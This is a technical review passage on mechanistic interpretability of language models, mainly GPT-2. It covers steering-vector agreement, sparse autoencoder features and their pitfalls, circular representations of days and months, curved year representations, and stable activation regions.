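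*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. The correlation between agreement and steering success ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of s divided by the total variance within the two classes, correlated with steering success about as strongly (0.69 to 0.82). Both correlations remained strong after controls for differences between datasets or between layers.

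Part of the correlation may come from the length of s. Bhattarai and Alhanai don't rescale s to a fixed length, so at small coefficients a vector twice as long has about twice the effect. Agreement also tends to be higher when s is longer, because s is long when the differences don't cancel. The share of answers that move the wrong way doesn't depend on length in this way, since doubling s leaves the sign of every effect unchanged. Braun's finding that this share falls as agreement rises is therefore better evidence of a real connection. The connection can't be exact, though, because pairs could agree perfectly along a direction that has no effect on later layers.

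Agreement can also rise without making steering more reliable. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. In some kinds, the prompts contained no answer letter, and the two in a pair differed in an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. For most datasets, vectors from only 10 of these pairs had a similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all the pairs, which implies an agreement of roughly 0.7 or more for single pairs. Yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. Agreement was probably high because the instructions are much the same in every pair of a dataset, so they contribute nearly the same vector each time, whether or not the behaviour has a direction.

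The vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86. Their success was correlated across datasets, but much less across individual questions. So it would be hard to call any one of them the direction of the behaviour.

### Three explanations for low agreement

Low agreement is not enough to conclude that a feature has no direction, because the pairs may be noisy. Bhattarai and Alhanai show this with artificial activations, in which a feature has a known direction and other features add random noise. Agreement still varied, and it was strongly correlated with how well the average recovered the known direction (a rank correlation of 0.90).

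Random noise is a poor explanation for why Braun's worst vectors fail, because most of it should cancel in the average. If agreement is 0.25, the part of each difference at right angles to the true average has about 15 times the squared length of that average. Averaging over 250 pairs reduces this to 15/250 = 0.06, so the estimated vector would have a similarity of 1/√1.06, or 0.97, with the true average, and more pairs would hardly improve it.

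Answer letters are a systematic source of disagreement. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to every difference, and the change of letter contributes (0, 2) or (0, −2). The differences are then (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and their agreement with it is only 0.45, although the behaviour's direction is the same in every pair. The length ratio is 2.2, close to the values in Braun's best datasets. One can test for this effect by computing agreement separately for pairs where the wanted answer is A and pairs where it is B. If the letters are responsible, agreement will be high within each group and low between the groups. Agreement across the whole dataset should also rise if the answers no longer involve letters.

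Another possibility is that one label covers several features, as Tan and colleagues suggest for behaviours they could not steer. For example, a dataset about seeking power might mix questions about money with questions about political office. If each subject has its own direction, sorting the pairs by subject should raise agreement within each group, and a vector from one group should steer new questions on that subject better than it steers other questions. The questions must be new because a clustering algorithm can always find groups with higher agreement among the pairs it sorts.

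Braun argues that such a mixture is unlikely because the distribution of the differences' lengths has a single peak in every dataset. But lengths can't rule out several directions, since the differences in the example with letters all have the same length and still form two groups.

Braun instead favours the explanation that many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so adding the same vector to every activation can't work reliably. The direction might change with context, as Du and colleagues found for sentiment in different tones, or the feature might lie on a curve, as the days of the week do. Tan and colleagues point out that testing steering on only one kind of prompt can't rule out a curve, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. When they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, vectors from the original prompts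 usually still worked, but less well on average.

Sorting the pairs into finer groups would help distinguish a curve, a mixture of features, and noise. With a mixture of two features, sorting by subject would reveal two directions, and splitting either group again would give the same direction in both halves. On a curve, agreement would rise within each narrower group, but the direction would keep changing from one group to the next. With noise, sorting would produce neither pattern, and cleaner pairs would raise agreement without any sorting. The correlations in these studies fit all three explanations, and Braun acknowledges that they don't establish a cause.

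### What may carry over to GPT-2

The link between agreement and reliable steering may also hold in GPT-2, since it appears in several model families. Tan and colleagues also found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They infer that steering success depends mostly on the dataset.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over to GPT-2, which was never trained as a chatbot. All these models were trained to follow instructions, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that evidence for linear representations in one model doesn't guarantee the same result in a model with different training data or architecture.

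Directional agreement may be easier to test in GPT-2 than in the chat models. In the film-review template from the sentiment experiments, one can replace "incredible" with "horrible" and change nothing else, so no answer letters confound the result. If the differences between such pairs agree with one another, the next step is to check whether they also agree with the differences between positive and negative reviews that people wrote.

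## Directions found by sparse autoencoders

The experiments so far began with a feature a researcher had chosen, such as fantasy or positive sentiment. Researchers can also find directions in GPT-2's activations first, without labels, and then look for what the texts with activations along each direction have in common. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

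### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector that plays the role of the offset, the dᵢ are directions of length 1, and the amounts aᵢ are never negative. The autoencoder computes each amount from the activation:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a vector of weights and cᵢ sets a threshold. Because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, a direction is active only if the weighted sum passes its threshold. Training adjusts b and all the dᵢ, eᵢ and cᵢ to reduce

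|x − x̂|² + λ Σ aᵢ

where x̂ is the approximation. The second term is the *sparsity penalty*. It pushes most of the amounts to zero, and the researcher sets its strength, λ.

In the invented model with two numbers per activation, the offset is (10, 1), fantasy adds (1, 2), kings add (2, −1) and ships add (−2, 1). Suppose the list contains these three directions, scaled to length 1, with eᵢ = dᵢ and cᵢ = 0. The fantasy story about a king has the activation (13, 2), and subtracting the offset b leaves (3, 1). The weighted sums are 2.24 for fantasy, 2.24 for kings and −2.24 for ships. Negative sums are set to 0, so the amounts are 2.24, 2.24 and 0. These amounts reproduce the activation exactly, and the penalty is 4.47λ.

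Papers usually call the entries in the list "features", though an entry need not match a property that a person can name.

### Public autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 autoencoders, each trained on the residual stream just before one of the model's layers. Each has 24,576 directions, 32 times as many as the activation has numbers. The training data were 300 million tokens from the same reconstruction of GPT-2's training text that Jorgensen used. These are the results for half of the layers:

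| Layer | Variance explained | Active directions per token | Directions that ever activate | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 98.1% | 19 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 44 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 57 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

The last column gives GPT-2's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token) when the approximation replaces the real activation. The normal loss is 3.3. The rise of 0.27 at layer 11 means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 24%, so the missing 7% of the variance affects the model's predictions. Variance explained probably overstates the quality of the approximation in GPT-2, because a few coordinates dominate the model's activations.

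Readers of the post disputed the loss figures, and one calculated a much higher loss at layer 1. Bloom rechecked the figures and stood by them, and a third researcher's results were closer to Bloom's. The growth in active directions from layer to layer is hard to interpret because Bloom used the same λ for every layer. Activations get longer in later layers, so a fixed λ puts less pressure on sparsity there.

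### A clear direction, an unclear one and a dead one

The website Neuronpedia has a page for each direction in Bloom's autoencoders. Direction 1294 at layer 2 was active on roughly 160 of about 3.1 million tokens (0.005%), which GPT-4o-mini described as instances of the word "closely". The direction's page also ranks tokens by wₜ · d, as Jorgensen and colleagues did for their genre vectors. The top ones include "closely", "aligned", "resembles", "regulated", "intertwined" and "guarded", most of which often follow "closely". So the direction connects the latest word in GPT-2's input with words it might predict next.

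GPT-3.5 had earlier described the same direction as "phrases indicating close relationships or connections". If that is right, the direction represents a meaning rather than a word. One could decide between the two descriptions by checking whether the direction is active on "linked" or "intimately".

Direction 2502 at layer 7 is active about 25 times as often, but its meaning is unclear. GPT-3.5's description on Neuronpedia is "phrases indicating a similar sentiment or action across different contexts", which would fit almost any set of texts. The top tokens are fragments such as "IELD", "ilton" and "ault".

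Direction 2953 at layer 2 was never active on the 3.1 million tokens. Its Neuronpedia page still ranks tokens, with "offence", "oral", "nap" and "hover" near the top. Any vector produces such a ranking, so a list of promoted words is evidence of meaning only if the words belong together. The highest score for direction 2953 is 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the "closely" direction and 0.82 for the unclear one.

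Some directions match broader features. Bloom's examples include one at layer 5 that is active on short stretches of thanks or apology, and one at layer 10 for violence and conflict. A reader found another at layer 5 for astronomy. These examples were picked by hand, and Bloom described them as anecdotal.

### The list depends on its length

A sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions, so it would return a list of directions even for a feature that lies on a circle. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the activations are sums of directions either. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that a large enough autoencoder could approximate any activations by reserving one entry for every training input.

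The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to use entries for combinations of features instead of separate features. In the example, describing the fantasy story about a king as fantasy plus king gave a penalty of 4.47λ. A single entry pointing along (3, 1) would need an amount of 3.16, for a penalty of 3.16λ. If the list has room for four entries, the exact description with the lowest penalty gives each of the four texts its own entry. The list then has no entry for fantasy, even though fantasy has a direction in this model by construction.

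Researchers call the milder version of this *feature splitting*, where several specific directions replace a general one as the list grows. Neuronpedia hosts a set of autoencoders that Bloom released in July 2024 for studying feature splitting in GPT-2 small. A related problem is *feature absorption*, where the general direction stays in the list but is inactive whenever a specific one covers the same text. A "fantasy" direction might then be active on fantasy stories about ships but not on those about kings. The number of directions for fantasy, and the texts that activate them, therefore depend partly on the autoencoder.

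A feature that is split across several entries can still have a direction. In the example with four entries, subtracting the factual king entry from the fantasy king entry gives (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2), and subtracting the factual ship entry from the fantasy ship entry gives (−1, 3) − (−2, 1) = (1, 2). The direction is the same in both cases, but one has to compare entries to find it.

The list of features an autoencoder finds can also depend on chance. In the discussion of his post, Bloom suggested training many autoencoders on the same model and checking that they agree. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

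### Top examples from one dataset

People usually interpret a direction by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that these texts can suggest different meanings in different datasets. They studied single neurons in BERT rather than autoencoder directions. For neuron 221, a pattern involving song titles disappeared when they searched 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

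Suppose, for example, that a neuron's value is the sum of how musical and how legal a text is. The texts with the highest values will be the most musical ones in a collection of song reviews and the most legal ones in a collection of court reports. Either collection alone would give a consistent but incomplete picture of what the neuron represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any dataset covers. They advise researchers to use several datasets. According to the survey, BERT's activation space still contained some directions whose meaning held across datasets.

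*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token should be less vulnerable, since they do the same thing in every context. The "closely" direction may also be less vulnerable. The astronomy direction is more vulnerable, because the texts on Neuronpedia all come from one collection of web pages. Running Bloom's autoencoders on fiction or scientific abstracts would be a simple check.

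### Autoencoders on random networks

Untrained models are a useful control for autoencoders, as they are for raw similarity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vectors for input tokens |
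|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Fully randomised | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | random, but fixed for each token |
| Partly randomised | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | trained |
| Initial | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | trained | new random vector at every occurrence |

They trained autoencoders with 64 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, and allowed 32 directions to be active at once. They then sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each direction from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated it. The randomised models' scores were much closer to the trained models' scores than to the control's.

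The directions in the randomised models can still be meaningful. In the partly randomised Pythia-6.9B, one direction at layer 24 was active on the word "tasks" and one at layer 12 on "small". Every occurrence of "tasks" enters the network as the same vector, and random weights turn it into a new vector that is much the same each time. Multiplying by a random matrix, as a randomised attention head does, also turns a sum of directions into another sum of directions. A direction for a word is therefore easy to find and describe, whether or not the model has been trained.

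To separate such directions from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth. In randomised models it stayed low, and directions with a wide spread tended to get poor scores. Only the trained models had directions that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. They therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

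In GPT-2 small, the direction for "closely" is therefore weak evidence, since a random network would probably have one too. The directions for astronomy and for thanks or apology are more promising, provided they are active on many different words.

### Near-random directions and missed ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave each direction a random starting value and kept its cosine similarity to that value at 0.8 or higher throughout training. On a test of automatic descriptions where guessing scores 0.5, these autoencoders scored 0.87 and normal ones scored 0.90. When a single direction had to detect a concept such as sentiment, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and normal ones 0.72. On a test of editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

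These directions can still partly match true ones, so they aren't simply random. If r is the random start and f is a true direction at right angles to it, 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, scores on the editing test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. But even the frozen directions detected concepts almost as well as trained ones. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

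The same study also tested whether autoencoders find directions that do exist. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders still explained 71% of the variance. Most of the directions they found were common ones.

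This test may be harder than finding directions in GPT-2 small, because 20 active directions in 100 dimensions interfere with one another more than 12 to 71 do in GPT-2 small's 768. Heap and colleagues ran an easier test, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions and about 5 active at a time. Their autoencoders recovered nearly all of the directions at the right penalty strength. It's unclear which test is closer to GPT-2, but a list with no entry for fantasy is little evidence that fantasy has no direction.

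### Subspaces instead of single directions

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, divides GPT-2 small's activation space into perpendicular subspaces, each with many dimensions. Their idea is that features that exclude one another can share a subspace without being confused. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so GPT-2 can store all possible previous tokens in one subspace.

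The method rotates the space and cuts it into blocks of coordinates. Within each block, it finds each activation's nearest neighbour, and it adjusts the rotation to make the distances between neighbours small. A block that mixes unrelated properties contains many combinations of them, so neighbours are far apart. The method merges two blocks if they still share too much information.

For one occurrence of the token "a" at layer 4, Huang and Hahn looked for other activations that were similar within a single subspace. In one subspace, the matches were all the token "a". In another, they all followed "under". In a third, they were near position 118 in the text, and in a fourth, they came from texts about licences or permission. Each subspace held the same kind of information for other tokens too. This fits the additive model, and the fourth subspace is a natural place to look for genre.

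For a more objective test, they patched one subspace at a time in tasks that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small, including the task with two names. If a subspace holds information such as the order of the names, patching it should have most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 if only one has any effect. The average was 0.71 for their subspaces, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.56 for subspaces built by grouping similar autoencoder directions.

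The subspaces' advantage over autoencoder directions comes almost entirely from adjusting for the subspaces' size and variance. Without these adjustments, the subspaces average 0.69 over the five tests and the autoencoder directions average 0.68. Adjusting is reasonable, since a large subspace can have a large effect just because of its size, but Huang and Hahn also chose their method's settings using the same tests. They compared activations within a subspace by cosine similarity, so they still assumed that individual values, such as different topics, are directions.

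### Evidence from GPT-2's weights

Knittel and colleagues looked for directions in the weights of GPT-2 small, without an autoencoder. Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation's 768 numbers, so its weights also form a vector of 768 numbers. If GPT-2 stores information by adding nearly orthogonal vectors, which Knittel and colleagues call *bundling*, a neuron can detect any of several words by using the sum of their vectors as its weights.

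Researchers tried to rebuild each neuron's weights as a plain sum of token vectors or of vectors that earlier parts of the model output. In the first layer, over 80% of neurons had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with such a sum. For example, neuron 1844 had a similarity of 0.69 with a sum of token vectors, mostly for male first names such as "Chris" and "Kevin". In the middle layers, 30 to 50% of neurons had a similarity of at least 0.3.

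These percentages need a baseline because the procedure picks the best matches from a very large set. If we choose a random target in 768 dimensions and add up the 40 most similar of 50,257 random vectors, each of the 40 has a similarity of only about 0.12 with the target, but their sum has a similarity of about 0.62. Real token vectors aren't random, so the correct baseline may differ. Running the procedure on shuffled weights could provide it. Until then, neuron 1844's words being nearly all first names is better evidence than the 0.69.

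A few matches are too close to be due to chance. The weights of neuron 2537 in layer 1 have a similarity of 0.91 with a combination of two vectors, the sign-reversed outputs of two neurons in layer 0. A combination of the best two of 50,257 random vectors would reach about 0.2. Here one layer reads along the same directions that the previous layer writes along. Knittel and colleagues also found a neuron in layer 7 that seems to promote "to" after words like "relation". Setting its output to zero lowered the score of "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

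Knittel and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors layers exchange in this way need not match anything a person would name. For instance, neuron 12 in the first layer responds to "CNN", "NBC", "TRUMP", "lying" and "Cold".

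## Days, months and regions, where one direction is not enough

When a sparse autoencoder splits a feature such as fantasy across several entries, one can still recover a single direction by comparing them. But its entries for the days of the week point around a circle, so no single direction passes through all seven. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this circle in GPT-2 small, along with similar circles for months and years.

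### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues grouped the directions from Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's directions, left out activations that used none of them, and applied PCA to the rest. At layer 7, one cluster was active on days of the week, another on months, and a third on years of the twentieth century. In each of these clusters, the rebuilt activations lay around a ring in calendar order.

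The reason for looking at clusters is the sparsity penalty, which favors describing a point with amounts that have a smaller sum. Describing a point on a circle of radius 1 with two perpendicular directions can take amounts that add up to 1.41, while a direction pointing straight at that point needs only 1. An autoencoder will therefore tend to learn many similar directions spread around the circle.

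The rings appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active, and the ring widens as activity increases, so the points roughly form a cone. Engels and colleagues had 1,000 clusters to look through and chose the components that showed the circles most clearly, so a few rings might appear by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these three because their points follow calendar order around the ring.

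### Features that no rotation can split

Two coordinates can describe two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation splits its coordinates into two parts that are either independent of each other or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts. Dog breeds are an example of parts that are never active together, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time. A feature that no rotation can split in either way is *irreducible*.

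A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1, so they are not independent. If a is 0.6, for example, b must be 0.8 or −0.8. Both coordinates are also usually nonzero. Rotating the axes does not change the equation, so this holds for any choice of axes.

Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. To measure independence, they tried 1,000 rotations and took the lowest mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. For the other condition, they found the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. On a combined score, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

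The score therefore picks out the known circles, but Engels and colleagues found few other features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the method missed them.

The result requires only a small change to the additive model:

x = Vp + b + v

Here p is a short list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the matrix V places it in activation space. If p has only one number, the equation reduces to the original model. Activations are still sums of separate contributions, but a contribution no longer has to lie along a line. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are "linear" in the sense that they lie in a plane, but they reject the claim that every feature has one dimension.

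### What seven points on a circle imply

Suppose that the activation for a day name is

x = b + f + r(u cos θ + w sin θ) + v

where f is what all day names share, r is the circle's radius, and u and w are perpendicular directions of length 1. The angle θ is 0° for Monday and increases by 360/7, or 51.4°, each day.

Averaging over the seven days cancels the circular parts and leaves b + f. Subtracting the average over ordinary text then leaves f. So mean-centring finds a direction for "is a day name", even though "which day" is represented as a circle.

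The same method fails for "one day later". The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are both vectors of length 0.87r, but their directions differ by 51.4°. After seven steps we are back at Monday, so the average step is exactly zero. This is an extreme case of the mismatch that Braun blamed for unreliable steering vectors. No single vector can move every day to the next, but a matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4° does.

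The cosine similarities between the days can test this arrangement. After subtracting the average of the seven days, they depend on how many steps apart two days are:

| Arrangement | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced circle | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Separate, perpendicular direction for each day | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Circle with half the variance, plus four other dimensions | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.35 |

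If the days were evenly spaced along a line instead, Thursday would be at the average, and the similarity between any two of the other days would be 1 or −1.

PCA would still show a perfect circle for the last row. The first two principal components place the days at equal intervals around a circle whenever similarity depends only on the number of steps between two days and falls with each step. A ring in a PCA plot therefore shows that neighbouring days have similar activations, but not that the plane contains everything GPT-2 represents about the day. Testing that would require computing the similarities before applying PCA.

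It is also unclear why the days form a circle. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) suggests that they may share a subspace because the model needs to represent their order. But neighbouring days may also occur in similar texts, which could make their activations similar even if GPT-2 never uses the order.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 questions about days correctly and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. The researchers therefore ran their interventions on two larger models, Mistral 7B (31 days and 125 months questions correct) and Llama 3 8B (29 and 143).

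They reduced the activations at the day name to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's ideal position on that circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

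This shows that the circle alone can carry the information about the day in these two models. The result also avoids a warning sign from the experiments on name order, where patching a single component had a larger effect than patching the activation that contained it. Engels and colleagues also report that patching the circle usually worked better than patching all five components. That comparison is less informative because they left the rest of the activation unchanged when they patched the components, and it could still have contained information about the original day.

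For most of these tests, they used a circle fitted to the task's own prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, they also tried the plane that their clustering method had found without labels. Moving the day within this plane made the new answer's score exceed the old one's by 2.01 on average, or odds of about 7 to 1, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When they applied both to layer 6, the unlabelled plane gave 2.32, while the fitted circle only brought the two scores about level. This is good evidence that the autoencoder found something the model uses.

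Engels and colleagues then placed activations at other points in the plane, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so each answer occupied roughly one wedge of the plane.

None of this shows that GPT-2 uses its own circles. The arithmetic prompts can't test this because GPT-2 doesn't answer them correctly. An easier task, such as continuing the list "Monday, Tuesday", might test it if GPT-2 small can do the task reliably.

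### Years on a bending curve

Years have an order but don't repeat, so a circle would be a strange way to represent them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked at the same years in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using three principal components instead of two. They found an open curve that bends through all three. They measured position along it by linking each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and taking the length of the shortest path from 1900. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

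A curve can be more useful to the model than a line because weighted sums can detect more things with it. Let z be the decade, so that z = 4 for the 1940s. If the activation contains only z, a threshold on a weighted sum can separate earlier decades from later ones, but it can't pick out the 1940s alone. If the activation contains (z, z²), the weighted sum 8z − z² is 16 for the 1940s, 15 for the decades on either side and less for all the others, so a threshold of 15.5 isolates the 1940s. Modell and colleagues suggest this is why models bend their representations into extra dimensions.

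The years are also unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. Distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years between two dates, so Modell and colleagues tried a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so the high correlation doesn't show that this exact formula is right.

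Cosine similarity matches distance only between nearby points on such a curve. Two distant years can be close together if the curve bends back, just as two towns on a winding road can be close in a straight line. Modell and colleagues' method can fail for the same reason if it falsely links two parts of the curve, which creates a shortcut.

The circles are not quite flat either. Modell and colleagues plotted the days and months in Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that both rings rise and fall along the third dimension. Other models contain more complicated shapes. Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3, and for the periodic table in a larger Llama model.

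### Stable regions

A different proposal is that features correspond to regions of activation space, and that the exact position inside a region matters little. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* by moving in small steps from one text's activation to another's. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

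They took the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, A and B, and ran the model on the first prompt with the activation

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original value. If the model responded evenly, this distance would grow steadily with α.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the result depended on the pair of prompts. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" as its last word, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar ones probably share one. Small changes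 to the activation have little effect on the output within a region but a large effect at its edge.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jumps, so the architecture alone does not explain them.

The link between regions and meaning is weaker. Janiak and colleagues count "to call her" and "to call him" as dissimilar, although their meanings are close, and count "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in" as similar. The regions may reflect what the model expects next more than what the text is about. The curves also show each distance as a share of the total change, not the size of that change, so a steady curve for "mist" and "dust" is consistent with a small change in output but doesn't prove that the change was small.

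The evidence for GPT-2 is less detailed. According to Janiak and colleagues, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found the same kind of jump in GPT-2 earlier in 2024. Janiak and colleagues also mention similar results of their own for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

A jump doesn't rule out a direction. Suppose that the model computes a weighted sum s, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 between the two prompts, and that its output is

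1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5)))

The output is 0.002 at s = 0.2, 0.12 at 0.4, 0.88 at 0.6 and 0.998 at 0.8. This gives two stable regions with a sharp boundary, although the model uses only one direction. Mistral's wedges similarly combine a continuous angle on the circle with a separate region for each answer.

### Polytopes and centroids

Sid Black and colleagues proposed in 2022 studying networks through much smaller regions, called *polytopes*. The weighted sum inside a ReLU neuron changes sign at a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes of all the neurons cut the space into polytopes. Inside each polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth version of ReLU, so GPT-2 is only approximately linear inside each polytope.

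Janiak and colleagues think their stable regions are much larger than polytopes. Their paths between dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one boundary each. They would expect many neurons to switch along such a path, but they did not count the switches.

Polytopes are themselves defined by directions, since each boundary comes from a threshold on a weighted sum. The two ideas therefore conflict less than they might seem to. According to Engels and colleagues, Black and colleagues propose using areas with few polytopes to identify where a linear representation could be valid. A feature might then have one direction in one part of the space and a somewhat different one elsewhere.

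Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, look for features in a summary of each region instead of in the activations. For a part of the network that turns x into several outputs, the *centroid* is

μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ1

where J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each entry of x, and 1 is a vector of ones. In other words, the centroid adds up how strongly all the outputs respond to each entry. Take a layer with the outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The activations (3, −1) and (8, −5) both have the centroid (1, 0), because in both cases only the first output responds. The centroid therefore depends on the polytope and not on the position within it.

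Walker and colleagues propose that features are directions among these centroids. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on coloured pictures of clothes and varied how well the colour predicted the type of clothing. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant. Centroids may therefore be more useful than activations for finding out which information a network uses.

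Walker and colleagues ran a narrower test on GPT-2 large. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 post, had used patching to identify a neuron in one of the model's MLPs that helps it predict "an". They gave the model a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, changed the neurons in that MLP one at a time, and measured how much the centroid moved. The known neuron scored in the top 0.2%, which places it among the top ten or so of the MLP's 5,120 neurons.

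Lee and colleagues list an earlier paper by the same researchers, which uses the same "an" example, among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. The neuron experiment is weak evidence against the hypothesis. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a neuron that promotes "an" does so along that vector's direction. The experiment shows that centroids can help locate such a neuron, but it doesn't show that "an" lacks a direction in the activations.

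Walker and colleagues themselves argue that features occupying regions still need directions. They offer a proof that a ReLU network can treat two sets of inputs as distinct features only if a hyperplane separates their activations at some layer. The proof assumes that a single neuron distinguishes the sets, though several neurons might do so together. They add that separation is not enough, because later layers can ignore it. If they are right, a feature could occupy an enclosed region at one layer but would have to become linearly separable at a later layer before it affected the output.

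### Why two groups cannot settle the question

The average activations for fantasy and sports stories are two points, and a line can be drawn through any two points. If genre were a direction, the difference between these averages would classify new stories, pass a split-half check and change the output when patched, but it could also do all of this if fantasy and sport were separate regions with nothing meaningful in between.

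Intermediate values provide a better test. In GPT-2 small, one could fill the film-review template with adjectives ranging from "awful" through "fine" to "superb", and compute the average activation for each of several levels of sentiment. The steps from one level to the next then show the shape:

| Arrangement | Cosine similarity of neighbouring steps |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 |
| Seven points on a circle | 0.62, with the last step returning to the start |
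| Gentle open curve | a little below 1, without returning |
| Separate regions, all equally far apart | −0.5 |

Two neighbouring steps share the average between them, so an error in that average pushes the steps in opposite directions. The similarity between the steps would then be below 1 even if the true averages lay on a straight line. Computing the two steps from different texts avoids this problem.

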